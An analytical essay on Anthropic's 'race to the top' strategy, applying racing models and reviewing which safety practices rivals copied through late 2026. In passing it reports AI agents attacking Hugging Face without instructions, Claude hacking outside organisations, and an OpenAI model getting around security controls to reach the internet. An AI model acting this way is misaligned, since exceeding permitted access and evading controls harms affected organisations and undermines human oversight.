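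Amodei also wanted governments to help, but he thought it too early to require an "AI MRI" by law. He proposed that they instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see who was behaving more responsibly, "fostering a 'race to the top'". But a company could truthfully say it had examined a model's activations even if no one knew how many faults this would catch. Until auditors measure detection and false alarm rates, such a rule would help people compare companies' effort more than their results.

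In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies, even in democracies, would slow down to address risk, and compared the attempt to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe". He thought a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if compelling evidence of danger appeared, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. Interpretability research would give companies a safe way to compete, and its findings might also justify limiting the wider competition between them.

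When Amodei did call for a slowdown, in September 2026, his reasons were AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without instructions to do so. Compelling evidence had changed his mind about slowing down, as he had predicted, but it did not come from interpretability. The agents' actions were alarming enough without a reading of their activations.

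### What theories of racing predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled the opposite process, a race to the bottom on safety, before Anthropic existed. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

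A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all the teams have chosen the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se to it. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, which gives

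s = μ / (en)

or total safety if μ is at least en. Precautions fall as the number of teams or their enmity rises. They increase with μ, because a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a race with e = 0.5. A team that drops all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill when μ = 1, but only a quarter of that gap when μ = 4.

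| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, three teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 63% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Every team's | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

The percentages are not forecasts, but they suggest that adding a third team usually increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Knowing more about capabilities also tends to increase the danger, although at μ = 1 the teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own.

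The bottom row is probably closest to today's industry, where companies publish their models' test scores. In that case, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the safety level from 0.8 to 0.2. Amodei reasons similarly about countries when he says that democracies could "spend" part of their lead over China on caution, and that a tie would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

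On its face, the model counts against starting another frontier company, but it leaves out the third premise. It has no recruits, customers or regulators, and every team has the same preferences. Its closest counterpart to Amodei's mechanism is enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues think people could reduce by building trust and sharing discoveries. When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Going from two teams to three therefore doesn't raise the risk if the newcomer reduces enmity from, say, 0.6 to 0.4. A company that publishes its safety research might have some such effect, though fierce competition for customers could cancel it.

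Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, allow for more of these influences. All three were then at OpenAI. They treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which companies would all do better if they were all careful, but each expects to lose by being careful while its rivals are not. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it does better to be careful too when

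pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

A company's payoff is a if both companies are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless.

Suppose a = 10, b = 2, c = 12 and d = 4. A company then gets 2 more by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both are careless and get 4 instead of 10. If researchers and customers avoid a careless company when a careful one is available, c might fall to 9. A company then does better by being careful if p, the chance that its rival is careful, is above two-thirds. If the same people also reward a company for being careful alone, raising b to 3, the threshold falls to one-half. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Amodei's recruits could turn a race to the bottom into a race to the top without anyone becoming less selfish. Trust still matters, because a company that expects its rival to be careless will be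 careless too.

Askell and colleagues expect companies to put more effort into safety when buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones, when courts or regulators make companies pay for harm, and when companies deal with one another repeatedly. They expect less effort when the leaders are close together, when the harm affects people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and when progress is so fast that companies have little chance to reward or punish each other's behaviour. Much of this suggests that a race to the top will be harder to sustain in 2026, when by Amodei's own account progress has sped up drastically. The analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which the researchers admit may be wrong. If latecomers can prosper by copying the leader, companies have less reason to hurry.

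Their point about buyers gives interpretability a role that Amodei mentions only in passing. They argue that customers, regulators and even developers cannot judge an AI system's safety, partly because neural networks are so hard to interpret. Tools that measured safety reliably would let the market reward the company with the safest model instead of the one with the best reputation for safety.

### Does taking part lower the risk?

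The theories identify two effects that pull in opposite directions, so the argument comes down to their relative size:

risk with Anthropic = risk without Anthropic − reduction from better norms + increase from faster competition

Taking part lowers the risk only if the reduction is larger than the increase. Amodei's 25% estimate is for the actual world, which includes Anthropic, so it is the total on the left. Many combinations of the other terms produce the same total, and the table shows two, using invented numbers.

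| | Anthropic helps | Anthropic harms |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without Anthropic | 30% | 21% |
| Reduction from better norms | 8 points | 2 points |
| Increase from faster competition | 3 points | 6 points |
| Risk with Anthropic | 25% | 25% |

A person who accepted the 25% figure could therefore conclude either that Anthropic had lowered the risk by 5 percentage points or that it had raised it by 4. The figure doesn't prove that Amodei should stop, as some critics claim, or that the world needs a careful developer, as some supporters claim.

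Amodei's call for pacing suggests a way to estimate how much risk speed adds. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, used well, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Suppose two extra years would cut the risk from 25% to 15%, or 5 points a year. If Anthropic's presence has brought powerful AI forward by six months, faster competition has added 2.5 points of risk, and better norms must remove more than that to outweigh it. If it has brought AI forward by only one month, the threshold is just over 0.4 points. The argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that others would build AI "nearly as fast", which he doesn't quantify.

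How much a lost month matters also changes over time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On that view, any acceleration Anthropic caused in its early years did little harm, but the same acceleration would do much more now. This makes the argument for founding Anthropic stronger than the argument for keeping it at the frontier. If the company stopped today, rivals would still have its published research, but they would lose a competitor whose practices they might want to match.

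Amodei says in Part 2 that "our track record validates the overall strategy". A track record can show that rivals adopted a practice after Anthropic did, but not what they would have done if Anthropic had never existed. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* (2026) that pressure from regulators could also explain why several companies have similar safety frameworks. Estimating the benefit would require cases where Anthropic's influence can be separated from industry-wide pressures, as well as an estimate of how much the better practices reduce risk.

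### Speed and second place

Amodei's critics start from his admission that being ahead accelerates the field. Zvi says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages its rivals to do both. Amodei answers with his first premise, that others would reach superintelligence nearly as fast without Anthropic. If that is true, one more strong company adds little speed. He also says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

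That premise may be partly self-fulfilling. When the January essay came out, Zvi objected that saying others will go ahead regardless amounts to a commitment to racing. The payoff calculation above partly supports him, since a company that thinks its rivals will never hold back has a low p and so a reason not to hold back itself. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust between companies can create more distrust, and recommend correcting the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do.

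Rivals' reactions to Amodei's September essay suggest that some were more open to slowing down than he had assumed in January. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Such statements do not commit either company to slowing down. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, would address this, because companies can more readily trust a promise to slow down if someone can check it.

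Zvi also uses Amodei's footnote to argue that if a company can raise standards from second place, it could avoid some of the harm of leading. Amodei would reply that the company would also lose some of its influence, but neither of them offers a way to measure how much. A company does not obviously need to be first to attract good researchers. Excellent models help, but it may not need the very best one. Being first probably matters more for attracting customers.

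Second place also has a drawback. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions when another team is close behind. A careful company would have to stay far enough back to avoid this and close enough to be worth copying, and there may be no such position. In the same model, it is better for a careful company to have a long lead, because only the winner's precautions matter. That is a serious argument for being in front, but it makes winning the goal, and Amodei rejects that interpretation of the race to the top.

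Askell and colleagues cite another way to reduce competitive pressure, OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. If companies believed promises like this, they would have less to fear from losing, so they could be more cautious. But a company with investors would find such a promise hard to keep, and each company would have to agree that the leader deserved its help.

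### How high is the top?

Rivals can copy all of Anthropic's safety practices and still be unsafe if those practices are inadequate. Zvi calls the current "top" woefully inadequate, and if he is right, spreading it is a poor reason to accept a faster race. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, admits that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, which gives this objection some support. Amodei could reply that the standard keeps rising, since a company that loses an advantage has to find a new one. But recruits and journalists reward practices they can see, so companies might compete hardest on those, even when less visible work would reduce the risk more.

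Steven Adler objects that a race to the top does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. In *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025), he accepts that competition can make products safer, because customers complain when models are unreliable. But he distinguishes "creating pressure to be safer" from making sure that nobody acts unsafely, which he calls the adoption problem. He thinks solving it requires "lifting up the floor", because relying on competition to make every relevant developer safe enough is dangerous.

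A race to the top could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe and still leave an unacceptable risk from one company that ignores it. Suppose, hypothetically, that four developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 10% chance, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27%. If the first four each reduce their risk to 2% and the fifth doesn't improve, the total falls to about 17%. Even if those four became perfectly safe, the total would still be 10%.

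Amodei largely agrees, which is why he proposes legislation in Part 2. Zvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In this version of the argument, a leading company shows that a practice is workable, and the law then requires it of everyone. Askell and colleagues' examples from older industries fit that sequence. They think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive. They also note that self-regulation seems to have worked better in the American nuclear industry than in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator could monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real penalties.

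This reply makes the strategy more credible but also changes what Anthropic has to do. If voluntary practices matter mainly as drafts for legislation, Anthropic's influence on lawmakers may matter more than its influence on rivals, and practices that don't become law will last only as long as companies want to keep them.

### What competition does to the company

The second premise is that a responsible company can compete, but competing may make it less responsible. A frontier developer needs enormous sums for computation, and its investors expect a return. Dubach writes that Anthropic was founded to raise its rivals' standards, but five years later it was valued at $380 billion and was one of the most aggressive companies at scaling up its models. Outlook India pointed to the same tension in September, when Amodei was calling for a slower pace while Anthropic was preparing to go public.

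Amodei can point to some protection against this. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to put profit first. Askell and colleagues also caution against assuming that companies care only about money, because employees often care about what they build, and treating a company as purely greedy can help make it so. But however generous its founders are, the company still has to pay for new data centres. Zvi thinks it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

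The fourth premise makes the problem worse, because a company that believes it does more good from the front can justify almost any compromise that keeps it there. It could release a model a little early, or relax a commitment that no rival has matched, reasoning each time that it would lose the influence it needs if it fell behind. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, in which each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the others. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Short of that point, the speed of its rivals limits how cautious it can be without giving up the lead.

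## The record: what rivals copied and what Anthropic gave up

Amodei believes Anthropic's record shows that it can raise rivals' standards by example. A practice supports this claim if Anthropic adopted it first, rivals then adopted the same specific practice, and some evidence suggests they did so because of Anthropic. That evidence could be a rival's own words or close timing, although a new law or an industry-wide scare might have had the same effect.

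| Practice | Did Anthropic act first? | Did rivals adopt it? | What else could explain their choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework tied to capabilities | Yes, in 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in similar form | Two government summits |
| Disclosure of safety practices under SB 53 | It backed a bill that legislators wrote | Yes, because the law requires it | The law itself |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Yes, in 2026 | OpenAI promised to | The attack on Hugging Face |
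| Interpretability research | No | Both rivals already did some | Their own research interests |
| No sales to Chinese-controlled companies | Yes | No, according to Amodei | |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Yes | OpenAI signed a contract | |
| Pausing work on frontier models in autumn 2026 | OpenAI announced a pause first | | OpenAI's own security incident |

The practices that spread were mostly cheap to adopt, at least at first. Those that cost Anthropic customers or contracts hardly spread at all.

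### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says the company modelled it on the biosafety standards of American laboratories. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels. A level 2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably, and not in more detail than an internet search would. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge, so Anthropic would have to protect its code better and block dangerous answers. If it couldn't do that at once, it would have to weaken the model or postpone its release.

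The policy faced a test in February 2025, when safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to come out, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed, a decision he called painful. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

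OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's RSP, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic, both companies planned to test models for dangerous capabilities and strengthen safeguards when a model crossed a threshold. The timing and content both support Amodei's claim that rivals adopt Anthropic's safety practices.

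It is less clear why rivals published their frameworks. The British government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies pledged to publish one. Under that pressure, rivals would probably have published something even if Anthropic had not existed. But governments left much of the content to the companies, so Anthropic's example may explain the frameworks' form better than their existence.

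### California's SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law and one of several state laws that require AI companies to describe their safety practices publicly. In October 2026 Amodei wrote, in a reply that Zvi reproduces, that the company had played a key role in the bill when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. He added that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version but that many others had a say in the result.

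Rivals have to comply with SB 53, so their compliance is not evidence of a race to the top in the original sense, though it fits the version in which legislation follows voluntary practice. Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework for two years by then, but OpenAI had also been publishing one for most of that time. The law's main effect on the leading companies may have been to stop them from dropping a practice they already had. How much credit Anthropic deserves depends on whether the bill would have passed without its support, and the only evidence here is Amodei's account.

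Amodei soon wanted more than disclosure. Quartz reports that in his January 2026 essay he cited SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early templates. By June, Anthropic had concluded in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving too fast for transparency alone to be enough. In an essay with the same title that month, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

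### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and direct access to employees, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Infobae calls this a serious measure that no other laboratory had, but notes that outside verification does not slow Anthropic's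 work.

OpenAI then made the same commitment. This is the strongest evidence for the race to the top, because the practice is specific and the two commitments came close together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay came out. The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI a reason of its own to invite outsiders in, and METR had already published an investigation of the attack in August. But OpenAI made its pledge two months after the attack, and only after Amodei had made his.

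Keeping the promise has been harder. Zvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article very critical of Anthropic, reports that METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic redacted from the published results most of the evidence METR found most informative. The terms allow redactions of sensitive material, but outside readers cannot tell whether a given redaction protects a trade secret or the company's reputation.

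Amodei also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and leading AI companies, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. If evaluators become common, it will be hard to separate Anthropic's influence from the White House's, though Anthropic committed first.

### Interpretability and other published research

Interpretability fails the first question, so Amodei's example depends on the claim that Anthropic's recruits pushed rivals to do more of it. He made a similar claim about his hiring method in a November 2024 interview with the journalist Eric Newcomer, which Sukheja quotes in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. New employees wrote to the companies they had rejected and listed their reasons. After five such letters, he said, "the other company gets really sick of it". He did not name the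 company or say what it changed.

Specific methods are easier to trace. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took up sparse autoencoders after Anthropic had published results with them, and DeepMind later cut back. Published research normally spreads this way, because scientists try methods that look promising and drop them when they stop looking promising, even if nobody fears looking irresponsible.

Constitutional AI, in which a central document of values and principles guides a model's training, probably spread the same way. In a passage Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei writes that other AI companies have since adopted aspects of it, but he doesn't name the companies or the aspects. If he is right, Anthropic may have raised safety standards more by publishing useful techniques than by shaming anyone. Universities and companies that trail the leading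 developer can also publish such techniques.

Rivals are still investing in interpretability. In November 2026, OpenAI made an arrangement with Goodfire, where Cammarata works. This fits Amodei's account, but OpenAI has good reason to study the inside of its models whatever Anthropic does, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

### Where rivals did not follow

By Amodei's account, rivals have not copied some of Anthropic's most expensive practices. He believes Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling AI services to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries, and that it is still the only one. Its filters against biological weapons misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them. Some competitors have responded by advertising that their models are more permissive, which is close to the opposite of a race to the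 top. Anthropic still supports export controls on chips, but Zvi writes that OpenAI has been withdrawing its support.

The clearest case of a rival declining to follow Anthropic came in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Amodei insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave him until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. Amodei refused, and the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had previously used for companies with links to Russia and China. That evening Altman announced that OpenAI had signed exactly the contract Amodei had turned down, according to Spider's Web's *Apokalipsa na własnych warunkach. Czy Dario Amodei uratuje wizerunek Doliny Krzemowej?* (2026).

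Marcus, by contrast, writes in *The whole thing was a scam* that OpenAI accepted terms fairly similar to Anthropic's, and that Altman had been working on the deal before publicly supporting Amodei. If so, OpenAI may have kept some of the same limits, and the government punished Anthropic for requesting terms close to those it then gave a rival. On either account, Anthropic's example did not stop its main competitor from taking the business.

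Spider's Web reports that within a day Americans were uninstalling ChatGPT at three times the usual rate, and that Claude reached first place in the App Store for the first time. This supports Amodei's belief that customers sometimes reward responsible behaviour, and it means Anthropic gave up less by refusing than it first appeared. According to the same article, Claude had been running in American military intelligence networks for a year and a half through the software company Palantir, so the dispute was over the limits on military use.

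Anthropic has also followed others. OpenAI disclosed an accident involving Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents nine days later. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Meta acknowledged a similar case in August. It also reports that Google disclosed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. This sequence, which OpenAI began, is evidence that public pressure and a rival's example can make companies more open.

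### The pledge Anthropic dropped

The original RSP committed Anthropic to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Marcus, who sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon that month, said it had "walked back its core safety pledge".

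The new policy's condition about a lead matters because it releases Anthropic from its promise to pause when rivals are close behind. Anthropic would give up the most by pausing then, but the promise would also do the most good, since Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader with a small lead will cut its precautions.

OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So the leading companies moved towards weaker commitments on the most demanding part of the frameworks, and Anthropic was not the first to do so. Shared competitive pressure explains this better than imitation does, but it also better explains some of the improvements credited to Anthropic.

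Amodei defends the new RSP as giving Anthropic flexibility it needed. This defense has some merit, since a pledge that a company would break under pressure is worth little, and the new policy replaces the old pledge with dated goals that outsiders can follow. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the archive of those goals, records that the company finished its automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But such a goal only measures whether Anthropic does some useful work on time, while the old pledge concerned what it would do if the work was not good enough.

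Anthropic had hoped that voluntary policies like its RSP would raise standards across the industry, and rivals did publish similar frameworks. But in November Amodei argued that only legislation could ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That position amounts to an admission that voluntary policies were not enough.

SB 53 gave critics another reason to doubt the RSP. Anthropic wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of Encode AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, calls it weaker than the RSP and says it contains no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. He adds that Anthropic was the first to make one. Zvi concludes that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and another "for real", a practice rivals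 could also copy.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Both complaints about the RSP come from a list Calvin published in October 2026. It covers nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that he thought undermined its commitment to safety. Four of them concern speed: Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on computation to accelerate its AI research, and reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.

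The other three concern what Anthropic told the government and the public. It wrote to Congress that the incidents in which Claude hacked outside organisations were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later withdrew that claim. After the White House accord, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". It also gave congressional offices a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

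Calvin's last complaint was the most damaging, because the draft conflicted with laws Anthropic had supported. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including, critics said, parts of SB 53.

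Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put the company's June proposals into legislative language and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic favoured narrow limits on state law, and only in exchange for a strong national standard. He also said it would revise the wording. Zvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a company circulates a bill, the bill is its request, and that this one did not contain a strong standard. Zvi's point is hard to dispute, since legislators usually bargain down a company's opening request.

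Amodei thanked Calvin for the criticism and accepted that some of the examples were mistakes. According to Zvi's summary, he agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the draft bill better. He considered the four items about speed ordinary business from before his call for a slower pace, and he defended the changes to the RSP and the separate compliance framework. In his view, many of the things Calvin objected to follow from Anthropic's strategy, which works much better when Anthropic is at the frontier.

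He then gave his own list of things Anthropic had done over the same period that helped safety and cost it money or political support:

1. It worked for SB 53 and other state laws.
2. It kept strict filters against biological weapons misuse, although they also block legitimate biologists.
3. It had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when its cyber safeguards were stronger.
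4. He argued publicly in June that government should be able to block model releases.
5. It stood by its position in the events of February 2026.
6. It kept advocating export controls on chips, against the wishes of partners it depends on.
7. It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control.
8. It published long reports on its models and their risks.
9. It contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

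The Mythos delay is the strongest example of Anthropic giving something up. Anthropic first let a limited set of partners use the model to fix weaknesses in their own software, and Amodei says it probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The benefit is harder to measure. He says many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available, but admits that Anthropic could have run the process better. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it.

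Some of the other sacrifices are less certain. Refusing the Pentagon's terms brought in new customers, and restricting sales to China fits Amodei's long-standing view that democracies should lead in AI. He grants that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for any of these decisions. Zvi doubts they were schemes, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

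Both lists can be right, because the two men are answering different questions. Amodei gives good evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, which supports his premise that a company can be responsible and still compete. Calvin's first four items are evidence that Anthropic also speeds up the race. That is an expected effect of the strategy, and it adds to the risk that better norms have to offset. To show that Anthropic lowers the total risk, Amodei would need examples of rivals that became safer because of it, but his list is mostly about Anthropic's own behaviour. In at least three of his nine items (the filters, the export controls and the Chinese sales), rivals declined to follow or moved in the opposite direction.

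### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares in the United States must first file a prospectus, called an S-1, and false statements in it carry legal risk. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026, the same month as the exchange with Calvin. Sukheja, citing Business Insider, reports that Anthropic told investors in the filing that its purpose and its "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" helped it attract and keep leading researchers and engineers. This partly supports the first step in Amodei's account of how recruits influence rivals, in which a company's reputation attracts people who can then tell others why they came.

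In the section on risks, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches. As an example, Anthropic said it had recently delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report that draws on CNBC, says Anthropic warned investors repeatedly before the flotation that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

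These warnings don't oblige Anthropic to choose safety later, but they make it somewhat easier, because shareholders cannot easily claim they weren't told. Anthropic raised about $81 billion, and its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day before falling to around $1.3 trillion. In The Week's *Anthropic*, a round-up of commentary, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compares Anthropic with Facebook, whose chief executive kept invoking the company's mission after its 2012 flotation while introducing harmful ways to keep people scrolling. The comparison is only a warning so far. Less than two weeks after Anthropic went public, Amodei announced that its next model would be late.

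### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next model until January. It had planned to begin in November, so the delay is at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models while its safeguards caught up. Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold on some newer models until filters against misuse improve. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before Amodei's announcement.

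Amodei said no security incident lay behind the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News adds that smaller research projects continue, which makes up for part of the delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if security is not good enough by January.

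Six weeks is a substantial delay if leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei argues. It would be nearly half of a three-month lead. But nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches objects, and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough. The S-1 is some evidence that the delay is real, since Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors there a month before Amodei's essay. Investors do not seem to have minded, because the shares rose about 5% that day, although index fund purchases may have helped.

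Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Safety research is exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The effect is probably small. Anthropic released frontier models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If it trained them at the same interval, the newest model would be off limits for this research 29% of the time, but researchers could keep using the previous one.

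Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long. The gap suggests how much caution he thinks is practical for a company whose rivals are free to carry on, and it is a more direct measure of the second premise than anything in his essays.

The waiting period is one of five principles in his outline for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally, or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block those with unacceptable risks. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators. Under the last principle, a government agency would control the pace of AI more generally by setting capability thresholds and stopping models that cross them without matching safeguards.

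Amodei also wrote that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. This is a clear change from the draft bill that leaked six weeks earlier, and critics such as Calvin and Zvi can reasonably claim some credit for it. Tech Trenches complains that large companies could afford all these requirements more easily than newcomers. But the rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so most small developers would be exempt.

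OpenAI responded within hours with a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits on how far AI's intelligence should exceed people's. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The timing again suggests that the two companies respond to each other, but Altman and Brockman set no threshold or timetable, and neither Lotz nor UA.News reports that OpenAI adopted Anthropic's six-week delay or 14-day wait.

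OpenAI paused before Anthropic did. In September it delayed training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, and later that month it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was reacting to its own incident, whereas Anthropic says it acted in advance. Acting in advance is a better precedent if rivals copy it, but by 5 December they had had only five days to do so.
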